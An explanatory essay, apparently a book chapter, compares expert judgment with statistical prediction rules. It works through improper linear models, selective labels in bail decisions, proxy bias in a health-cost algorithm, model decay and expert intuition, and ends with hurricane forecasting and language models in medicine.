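Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and at coding them, but bad at combining them. In his example, one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a high score can make up for lower grades. But few know both how widely each number varies among applicants and how well each predicts success, so most can't say how much a higher score should count against lower grades.

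### Improper linear models

Dawes showed that a formula can beat experts even if its weights are quite bad. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best available for predicting the outcome, as when a statistician fits them to past cases, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition. In one improper model, he and a colleague subtracted how often a couple argued from how often they made love. Among 42 couples, all 12 who were unhappy argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did.

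Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tested models with random weights. For each of five data sets, they made 10,000 models, fixing in advance only whether each fact counted for or against the outcome. They first put all the facts on a common scale so that a test score in the hundreds wouldn't outweigh a grade average of 3 or 4 just because the number was larger. The table gives the average correlations with the outcome.

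| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
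| Values of ellipses (a laboratory task) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges in every task. Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. If random weights do just as well, the expert's particular weights contributed little beyond correctly indicating whether each factor raises or lowers the prediction. That undermines the explanation that models of judges succeed by keeping an expert's wisdom and leaving out his lapses.

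Formulas with quite different weights tend to give similar answers. If two unrelated facts, X and Y, are on the same scale, the predictions of X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²), or .80, even though each formula gives double weight to a different fact. If X and Y correlate at .5, as related facts such as test scores and grades might, the predictions correlate at .93. Reversing the direction of a fact lowers the correlation much more. This makes the judges' average G of .81 less impressive, because a judge can reach a high G by knowing little more than which facts count for and which count against.

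Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in small samples, so equal weights can even beat them. Dawes puts the turning point at about 15 or 20 cases per fact in the formula. The grade predictions used ten facts about 90 students, or nine students per fact, and equal weights did slightly better. The MMPI data had 11 scores for 861 patients, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights did much better (.46 against .34).

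Weights mattered a good deal in the study that made models of judges famous. Fitted weights beat the average psychologist by .18, and consistency alone accounts for only .03 of that. But Goldberg's own formula did almost as well without fitted weights, so most of its advantage must have come from choosing the right scores and giving them the right signs. Dawes thought experts did that part of the job well. The psychologists seem to have been worse at it than he thought, though Goldberg had many formulas to choose from.

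### Base rates and feedback

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. In an invented example, 20 of 100 parolees reoffend. Twelve of those 20 had quarrelled with prison staff, as had 24 of the 80 who did not reoffend. Only 12 of the 36 who quarrelled reoffended, so a parolee who has quarrelled is still twice as likely to stay out of trouble as to reoffend. Someone who looks back over the cases of those who reoffended may nevertheless treat a quarrel as a strong warning sign, because most of them had one.

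Dawes and colleagues trace this kind of mistake to working backwards from outcomes. Someone who starts with a failure and looks for its causes doesn't see the people who had the same history and did well, so they can easily confuse explaining an outcome with being able to predict it.

The lens-model equation does not capture errors that affect every case equally. If an interviewer overstates each prisoner's risk by 20 percentage points, the correlation between his estimates and the outcomes stays the same, even though he may recommend keeping far more harmless people in prison. An actuarial table avoids this error because it consists of past rates. An equal-weight formula only ranks people, so its user still needs records of past outcomes to set a cut-off.

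Experts could correct their weights and their estimates of the base rate if they learned how their cases turned out. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists check their prognoses years later, or keep written records, without which they may remember their predictions as better than they were. Experts can also influence the outcomes they use to check their predictions. In an example that Dawes borrows from Einhorn, a waiter who expects a poor tip gives the table less attention, gets a poor tip and concludes that he was right. On a psychiatric ward, staff who expect a patient to become violent may take precautions that prevent the violence, which makes their prediction look wrong.

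People learn slowly even from accurate feedback when outcomes depend heavily on chance. If a fact raises the risk of reoffending from 20% to 30%, an interviewer should expect six of 20 parolees with that fact to reoffend instead of four, and chance alone often produces a difference of two. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling judges the outcomes helped them learn, which fits Goldberg's experience with his practice sessions. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help, but an organisation that knows this already has most of what it needs to write a formula.

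After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at giving each piece of information the right weight.

### Predictions scored by their average

Recht argues that if researchers judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction is bound to be a statistical one. This explanation does not depend on human psychology. His derivation applies to questions with a few possible outcomes and facts recorded in a fixed format. In the simplest version, the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the forecaster makes a prediction p, and a scoring function S(p, y) sets the penalty for each case.

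1. Sort the cases into groups whose recorded facts are identical. Nothing in the data distinguishes the members of a group, so they should all get the same prediction.
2. Let q be the share of a group for whom the event happens. The group's average penalty is q × S(p, 1) + (1 – q) × S(p, 0).
3. The average penalty over all cases is the average of these group penalties, with larger groups counting for more. The prediction for one group does not affect the penalty for any other, so the forecaster can choose the best p for each group separately.
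4. The only things in the group's penalty besides p are q and the scoring function. The best prediction therefore depends only on the outcome rate in the group and the way researchers keep score.

The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, penalizes a forecast p by (p – y)², where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. If everyone in a group receives the same forecast and the outcome occurs for a fraction q of them, the average penalty is q(1 – p)² + (1 – q)p², which simplifies to (p – q)² + q(1 – q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 – q), and (p – q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's outcome rate.

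Suppose 30% of a group of parolees reoffend. A forecast of .3 for everyone has an average squared error of .21. An expert who can't tell who will reoffend, but gives half of them .1 and the other half .5, has an average squared error of .25. His forecasts also average .3, the correct rate, so the extra .04 comes entirely from his inconsistency.

The choice of score settles which prediction is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". If researchers count correct predictions, the forecaster does best by predicting that nobody in this group will reoffend, which is right 70% of the time because 30% do. Someone who picks 30% of the group at random as future offenders will be right only 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3).

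The derivation proves that nobody who has only the recorded facts can do better on average than a table of the true rates. An expert who always gave the true rate would do equally well. The derivation does not prove that any actual rule beats any actual expert, because nobody knows the true rates until the outcomes are known. Recht acknowledges that a rule has to estimate them from earlier cases, which works only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

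Making good estimates is hard even when nothing has changed. Burgess's 21 factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 2,097,152 ways, and he had at most 3,000 men, so for nearly every combination he had no past cases to count. His count avoided this problem by treating all men with the same total as equally risky, which may be wrong. An expert who noticed that two factors were especially dangerous together could predict better than Burgess's count, and Recht's derivation doesn't rule this out. The evidence that experts usually don't predict better comes from the comparative studies.

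The quality of the estimates also depends on whoever builds the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1980 study by the statistician Donald Rubin, who predicted students' performance at 82 law schools from their undergraduate grades and admission test scores. Weights fitted to each school's previous year reflected the school's peculiarities but also a lot of chance, while the average weights for all the schools ignored real differences between them. Weights between the two generally predicted better than either. Recht adds that a rule can fail because it uses too few facts or too many, or because records are incomplete. An agency therefore has to compare the predictions of the rule it has bought with its own staff's on new cases, because the derivation is not a reason to trust that particular rule.

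## When measured accuracy misleads

A rule can predict an agency's recorded outcomes better than its staff do and still lead to worse decisions. The records may leave out many of the people the agency deals with, or contain only a stand-in for what the agency cares about. A hit rate also weights all mistakes equally, and conditions can change after the rule is tested. These problems bear on premise 2, that the accuracy researchers have measured is the accuracy that matters in use.

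### Outcomes nobody observes

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

The missing outcomes matter most when the judge has seen something that the records leave out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, gives the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge detains the 40 with gang tattoos. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60 he releases, so a rule built from these records puts the risk for all 100 at 20%. If half of the detained men would also have been rearrested if released, the true figure is 32%. A court that followed the rule and released everybody would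 see 32 rearrests instead of the 20 it expected. Cross-validation would not expose the error as long as the same judge decides whom to release, because the new cases would have the same gap as the old ones.

But the tattoos may not predict reoffending. In that case the rule's 20% is right, and the judge has locked up 40 people for no good reason. The records look the same either way, so researchers have to assume how prisoners would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of a Virginia sentencing tool in which Stevenson and Doleac assumed that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

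The judge has the same problem as the rule, because he never learns what the people he detained would have done if released. He could go on treating tattoos as a sign of risk for his whole career. Selective labels are a reason to doubt comparisons between judges and rules, whichever comes out ahead, but not a reason to prefer the judge.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution to the problem. They built a machine-learning rule to predict whether defendants in New York City would fail to appear in court, using recorded facts such as their criminal history. The rule combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones. They then made use of the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more people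 than others.

The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 fail to appear.
2. Stricter judges release 80 of every 100, and 15 of those 80 fail to appear. Because assignment is random, both groups of judges see a similar mix of defendants.
3. The researchers start with the 90 people the lenient judges released and remove the 10 whom the rule rates as riskiest. That leaves 80, the same number that the stricter judges release.
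4. Suppose 6 of those 10 failed to appear. Then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 for the stricter judges.

In this example, the rule detains as many people as the stricter judges do, with a fifth fewer missed court dates. The calculation includes every outcome because the lenient judges released all 90 people.

However, this method works only for a policy that detains more people than the lenient judges do. It can't show what would happen if the 10 in every 100 defendants whom even the lenient judges detained were released, and a rule that made all bail decisions would release some of them. The researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They then checked how the results changed under different assumptions about what the judges had seen.

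In one simulation, the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime. The rule could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. The stricter judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of risk instead of concentrating them on the most dangerous people. Judges also seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. Even a model of the judges' own decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.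 Goldberg found the same pattern with psychologists, though the judges were making real decisions.

How far to trust the percentages depends on assumptions about the judges. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that pooling the judges in this way requires three:

- A judge weighs the costs of detention and release in the same way whatever the defendant's characteristics.
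- All the judges weigh those costs in the same way as one another.
- They all get equally useful information that is missing from the records, such as what they observe in the courtroom.

The last of these could easily fail. Suppose the lenient judges release more people because they are better at telling in court who will come back. Then they have already screened the 90 defendants in the example better than the stricter judges could have, and some of the advantage attributed to the rule would be due to the lenient judges' skill.

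Rambachan relaxed these assumptions and analysed the New York judges one at a time. He estimates that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The true share could be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no plausible preferences or private information could explain. Still, this is a much weaker claim than saying a rule would do better than the judges in general.

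Courts were also not using the rule that Kleinberg and colleagues tested. Most risk scores in criminal justice are simple points systems, and the only deployed machine-learning tool that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify was Pennsylvania's for parole. They also describe a study in which Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that many American courts use for bail. In that study, judges could choose only between a signature bond and cash bail of different amounts. The score's recommendations had a higher error rate and more false positives than the unaided judges' decisions. A court that uses that score can't cite the New York results as a reason to stop reviewing its recommendations.

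### Health costs and health needs

A proxy target is a recorded quantity that a rule predicts in place of the thing the decision is about. In the best-documented case, American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score that predicted how much patients' care would cost.

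A rule that accurately predicts the cost of patients' care will underestimate how ill Black patients are if cost is used as a stand-in for illness. Cost seems a sensible stand-in because sick people need more treatment, but American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically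 identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A conventional test would not have found this fault, because the rule's developers would have checked its predictions against costs. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. That also made it possible to repair the rule. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. (PBS gives 84%.)

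Criminal justice has a similar problem, because its rules predict arrests and convictions instead of crimes. Suppose 30% of the parolees in each of two districts commit a new offence, but police catch half of the offenders in one district and a fifth in the other. The recorded rates are then 15% and 6%. A rule that uses the parolee's district will predict arrests better than one that ignores it, but will predict actual offending worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) therefore argues that adding informative data can make a rule worse when its target is a proxy.

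Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court. That favours the New York study, which mainly used this outcome. Parole boards can't avoid the problem by relying on judgment, because their members also learn about arrests rather than crimes, and they don't have the data to check for the difference between districts.

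### Goals the prediction leaves out

A judge may also have good reasons for a decision that are unrelated to the predicted outcome. In sentencing, judges usually consider what punishment the offence deserves and whether it will deter others. A judge who imprisons an elderly man for murder may agree with a score that puts his risk of reoffending near zero. If researchers treat the sentence as a prediction, they will count it as a mistake. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs.

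This problem affects bail decisions less, because the law restricts what judges may consider. Still, a judge might care more about violence than about missed hearings, or might hesitate to detain someone who would lose his job. Kleinberg and colleagues address the first concern by showing that violent crime fell too, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the gains remained when the researchers accounted for concerns about defendants' jobs and marriages.

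Rambachan shows why some such restriction on judges' goals is unavoidable. If a judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant, any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction, because he may have valued releasing those particular people. Researchers therefore have to assume that some facts, such as a history of missing court, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. They can then look for defendants whom the judge ranked in the wrong order. If he releases a group with a high rate of failure to appear and detains a similar group whose rate must be lower, no trade-off between liberty and missed hearings can justify both decisions.

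A risk score can leave out goals that matter in sentencing, which is a serious objection to letting it determine a sentence but a weaker one to using it to predict risk, because an agency can pursue those goals separately. For example, the agency can set a different cut-off for violent offences or exempt people with small children from detention. Writing these choices down also lets others criticise them, which is difficult if each judge makes them in his head.

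### When the more accurate rule does more harm

The ranking of the three parole forecasters depended on how bad each kind of mistake was. A ranking can depend on this even when one method has a clearly higher hit rate. In an invented example, a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a dangerous infection, and 50 of them have it.

| | Infected, flagged | Infected, missed | Healthy, flagged | Hit rate | Harm if a miss counts 1 | Harm if a miss counts 10 |
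| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 20 | 30 | 10 | 96% | 40 | 310 |
| Doctor | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 100 | 145 |

The rule makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the doctor. But if missing an infection is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the rule does more than twice as much harm. They do equal harm if missing an infection is 3.4 times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

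The rule may only need a different cut-off. If its output is a probability, p, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, then treating a patient has an expected harm of 1 – p and not treating him has an expected harm of k × p. The hospital should treat whenever p is above 1/(1 + k), which is about 9% if k is 10. A rule that flags only patients with a risk above 50% will do badly even if its probabilities are perfect. The hospital can change the rule's cut-off in an afternoon, but persuading 50 doctors to apply the same one would take much longer. Somebody still has to choose k, because data on past patients can't determine how bad a missed infection is.

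Grove and colleagues noted in 2000 that comparisons of experts with rules had not weighted errors by how much harm they cause. Researchers have since addressed this, at least for bail. Kleinberg and colleagues held either crime or jailing constant, so they did not have to choose a weight. A rule that reduces one without increasing the other is better for anyone who wants less of both, whatever weight they give each.

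Rambachan scored each policy by a weighted average of the share of released defendants who failed to appear and the share of defendants detained. Because nobody knows how the detained people would have behaved, he compared the policies under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the data. Replacing judges only in decisions at the extremes of risk, where their predictions were systematically wrong, never made the result worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in every decision improved the result under some weights and worsened it under others, by as much as 25%.

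These results give premise 2 mixed support for bail. Good evidence shows that a rule would improve some decisions, however one weighs the errors against each other. The case for giving the rule all the decisions depends on that weighting and on what one assumes about people whom no judge would release.

### Decay, faulty inputs and gaming

A rule can lose accuracy when new cases stop resembling the old ones. One well-documented failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sold the model to American hospitals to alert staff to patients likely to develop the condition. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

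One measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives .5. The company told hospitals that the model's AUC was between .76 and .83, but in Michigan it was .63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 12% of those involved sepsis. It classified roughly 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

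The drop may partly reflect different definitions of sepsis, not only different patients. Change over time also caused problems at the hospital, which switched the alerts off in April 2020 after covid-19 changed its mix of patients and the model began raising false alarms, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Errors in the data can do similar damage. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistent predictions in criminal justice, notes that errors can enter twice, first in the records that developers use to build a rule and again when an official fills in the facts about a new case. Money can also influence the people who collect the data. Sometimes the score itself distorts the records. If parole officers watch "high-risk" people more closely, they will catch more violations, which will then count as confirmation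 in the next version of the rule.

People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. If a parole rule gave points for completing courses, prisoners with no interest in a course would enrol, and completing one would be a weaker predictor of who was likely to reoffend. TIGER is hard to game in this way because it relies on facts such as age at first arrest. But this also means that a prisoner can do little to improve his score, which was Calvin Alexander's difficulty.

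Human judgment is open to the same problems. Prisoners can rehearse remorse for a parole board, and Grove and Meehl noted that clinicians carry old habits to new places. In April 2020, doctors did have one advantage over the sepsis model because they knew there was a pandemic. But Wong and colleagues could measure the model's failure because its scores for every patient were on record. Few hospitals could calculate what share of sepsis cases each doctor had missed.

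### The critique of predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use many of these faults to make a general case against using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. They argue that the faults recur across applications, are hard to fix technically, and cancel out the benefits that developers advertise. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these faults.

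One of their objections applies even to perfectly accurate predictions. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing their court date, one because he has no way to get there and the other because he plans to leave the country. A bus ticket would solve only the first problem. A court needs to know what difference its action will make, but a risk score estimates only what will happen under existing practice. The hospitals in the cost case made the related assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care.

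Recht notes that Meehl framed his questions around the effects of actions, such as whether shock therapy would relieve a patient's depression. Most later studies tested easier questions. An agency can measure some of the effects of its own actions by running an experiment, for example by sending reminders to a random half of defendants and seeing who responds.

The critique is convincing as a list of things to check before buying a rule, but less so as a reason to presume against rules, because it places the burden of proof on only one of the two methods. A parole board that releases people based on its own sense of who is dangerous is also predicting individuals' futures from arrest records and courtroom impressions. Few boards could show that they predict the right thing, for the right population, with tolerable errors, as the presumption requires of a rule. The argument is strongest where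 an agency could manage without predicting at all, for instance by offering every defendant a ride to court.

Wang and colleagues also object that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. Appeals and mandatory review both have this cost, although appeals involve fewer cases.

### What a reviewer could notice

A person who reviews one case at a time is well placed to catch faulty inputs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple rules to the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas, and found that between 2% and 33% of each judge's cases did not fit. The researchers checked a sample of these against hearing records and probable-cause forms. Every sampled case involved an error in the data, charges in another county that the data left out, or a detail of the case that the judge had mentioned. The study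 shows that the judges had information that was missing from the data and so unavailable to a rule, but it does not establish that their decisions in these cases turned out better.

A reviewer can also tell when a case involves a goal that the prediction leaves out, such as letting a defendant care for a child. The reviewer may spot a doubtful certificate from a prison course, but would need records on many prisoners to discover that completing the course no longer predicted anything.

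Proxy targets are much harder to notice. The hospital in the cost study already had a form of review. It referred everyone who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who received information about the patient and considered whether the programme would help. In Obermeyer and colleagues' figures, 18.2% of patients in the programme were Black, hardly more than the 17.7% among those the score selected automatically. Each doctor could see that a particular patient was ill, but not that, across thousands of patients, the same score meant more illness in one group than in another.

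The same is true of decay and badly chosen cut-offs. If the real risk in a group rises from 20% to 30%, an auditor with 1,000 cases will find about 300 bad outcomes instead of 200, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 25 or so. A reviewer who sees a few of those cases a month has almost no chance of noticing the change. Neither a reviewer nor an ordinary audit can detect errors caused by selective labels, because neither has outcomes for the people who stayed in jail. To learn about those people, a court has to release some it would otherwise have detained, or compare judges who already differ in how many they release.

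## Tasks where experts match or beat rules

Experts clearly beat the rule in eight of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, and in seven of those eight they had more information than the rule did. The extra information may not explain their success, because across all 136 studies, experts with extra information did no better against the rule than experts without it.

### Why extra information rarely helps

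Both findings can be true because experts also had extra information in many of the studies they did not clearly win. They had it in most of the 136 studies. If the number was 90, they clearly won 7 of those 90 (8%) and 1 of the other 46 (2%). Extra information may have helped occasionally, but more than nine times in ten it did not lead to a clear win. Anyone who looks only at the eight wins will overestimate its value.

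Even the gap between 8% and 2% could be due to chance. If experts had more information than the rules in two thirds of all the studies, a random draw of eight would include at least seven such studies nearly one time in five. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight results to a mixture of sampling error and extra information. They suspect that extra information also helped experts match the rules in many of the other studies.

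An additional fact improves a prediction only if it bears on the outcome and the expert gives it roughly the right weight. Sarbin's counsellors had interviews and lists of hobbies but predicted grades no better than an equation with two terms. Intensive-care physicians, who could see their patients, predicted deaths better than the scoring systems did. Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that nobody had produced a clear, replicated example of informal judgment doing better. The pooled intensive-care result, which came ten years later, is a reasonable candidate for such an example.

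### Conditions for reliable expertise

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposite attitudes to expertise, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. What the expert can see must be regularly related to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt he understood each one, but the training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, mostly with success.

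Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and listed the signs they were using. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a rule built from that literature would have missed them.

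Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. Many of the experts studied in the literature that followed Meehl's book come from this second group. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because someone can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at noticing fraud. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which of their judgments are skilled.

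These conditions explain when practice makes someone better than a novice, which is a lower standard than beating a rule. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues, but an expert whom colleagues admire may still predict less accurately than a formula. Kahneman and Klein expect rules to beat people comfortably when patterns are faint, because people miss them or apply them inconsistently, and when patterns are almost perfectly reliable, as in running an airport's automatic trains, because people's attention sometimes lapses. They think most of the tasks in Grove and colleagues' review had faint patterns. The review also left out non-human outcomes such as the weather and horse races, so it could not have found exceptions there.

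Experts therefore have their best chance where the patterns are strong enough to learn but nobody can build a good rule. Building one requires some confidence about which facts matter, a measurable outcome, records of similar cases, stakes high enough to justify the expense, and conditions that will not soon change. A fire service, for example, has few records of what a commander saw and heard in the minutes before a floor collapsed.

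In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl proposed a different condition, that the expert has a well-confirmed theory of what causes the outcome. An engineer with such a theory can tell that a bridge of a new design will not carry a certain load, even though there are no past bridges of that design to count. Nobody has a comparable theory of why one parolee reoffends and another does not. The expert's advantage may not last, though, because a computer program can usually apply a theory that precise.

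### Hurricanes and violence

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center meet all of these conditions. They know the physics of the atmosphere, and every six hours they predict where a storm's centre will be at intervals from 12 hours to five days ahead. They soon find out whether they were right. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives their average error in the Atlantic in 2025, which ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. Errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

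The centre also compares its errors with those of a simple model that uses only a storm's current behaviour, such as its motion, and the records of past storms. Skill is the percentage by which the forecasters' error is smaller than that model's. If the simple model misses by 200 miles and the forecasters by 60, their skill is 70%. In 2025 skill ranged from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at two days. The forecasters also beat nearly all the more sophisticated models, including the normally reliable ones that combine several others.

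The exception was a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, which was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Its lead has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season, up to early September, the model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. In 2025, human forecasters were still better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly.

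The official forecast does not test unaided judgment either, because forecasters have long consulted computer models. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the centre began using the new AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. So by 2026, highly skilled forecasters with access to a range of models were predicting tracks less accurately than the best single model.

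Predicting violence years ahead meets none of the conditions, because the patterns are weak and feedback comes late or never. Rules do better than experts here, as the conditions would suggest. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen et al., 2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted both violent offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment.

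The tools are still often wrong about the people they flag. Palo Alto University summarizes an earlier meta-analysis in which 41% of people classed as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* says psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s because of false positives. If six in ten people flagged by the modern tools are also false positives, courts that switch to these tools still have the same problem.

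The two cases support Kahneman and Klein's account of where experts become skilled, but not using the same conditions to decide where experts should overrule a machine. A developer also needs regular patterns and prompt, measurable outcomes to train a good model. The hurricane forecasters probably outperformed most models for so long in large part because better models were hard to build, and that has changed quickly.

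### The scope of Meehl's question

The comparative studies also cover only some of the questions that professionals face. Recht identifies three restrictions in how Meehl set up the problem: the question has few possible answers, the facts are machine-readable, and researchers judge the predictions by their average success.

Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. For example, a parole board might ask what arrangements would help a man stay out of trouble. Unlike the question of whether he will reoffend, which has two possible answers, this one has countless answers, and no table of past cases lists them.

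A forecast's average error can leave out qualities that matter to its users. DeepMind had the lowest average error for the track of Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped about from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. An official deciding on an evacuation may prefer a forecast that doesn't reverse itself every six hours. Local 10 reports that the hurricane centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

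That example both illustrates and weakens Recht's point, because researchers can measure consistency too. Cangialosi and colleagues tracked how much each forecast changed from one cycle to the next and found the official forecasts notably steadier over 2023–25. Problems with averages often come from averaging the wrong thing. A better average does not answer Recht's deeper objection, which is that a person on the receiving end of a decision cares about its effect on him.

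### Language models and the choice of treatment

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let prediction rules use more kinds of information. Recht notes that these models can process detailed electronic health records, and that more information becomes machine-readable every day. A prison could now base a prediction on caseworkers' notes and the transcript of a hearing. This reduces the kind of advantage that experts had in seven of Grove and colleagues' eight exceptions, although the models still cannot use impressions that nobody writes down.

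Medicine offers a test of how well AI models handle problems with more than a few possible answers. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that diagnosis and treatment are different kinds of problem. To make a diagnosis, a doctor matches the patient's symptoms to a familiar pattern, and AI systems now do this as well as doctors or better. Choosing what to do next means weighing several reasonable options, including which tests to run, which treatments to try and what to monitor. Parsons thinks doctors are still better at this.

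A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that the difference is so sharp. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers gave 92 physicians five complex cases based on real patients and asked them to balance tests, treatments and risks. Some used only their normal resources, such as Google and a medical reference site, while others could also use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better. Every participant was a physician, so this comparison doesn't show that the model would have chosen better treatments by itself. But it almost certainly contributed something useful to these open-ended decisions, and developers have since released much stronger models.

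The trial also shows why such questions are hard to settle. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, and a later test may show which. But when several treatments are reasonable, researchers have to score answers against what other experts consider good practice, so a model that chose better than those experts could lose marks. The best choice may also depend on whether the patient dreads surgery more than a lifetime of pills. A doctor or a language model can ask about such preferences, but neither can learn them from the outcomes of past patients.

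The evidence for actuarial rules also doesn't automatically carry over to language models. Unlike those rules, a chatbot asked for a treatment plan may give different answers on different days, and nobody may have checked its plans against patient outcomes. A hospital would need to test the chatbot on the decisions it will make, as it would test a new doctor.

### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

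Neither experts nor rules can predict some outcomes well. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task itself is impossible, and argue that no one could have foreseen the 20th century because its course depended on whether the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male.

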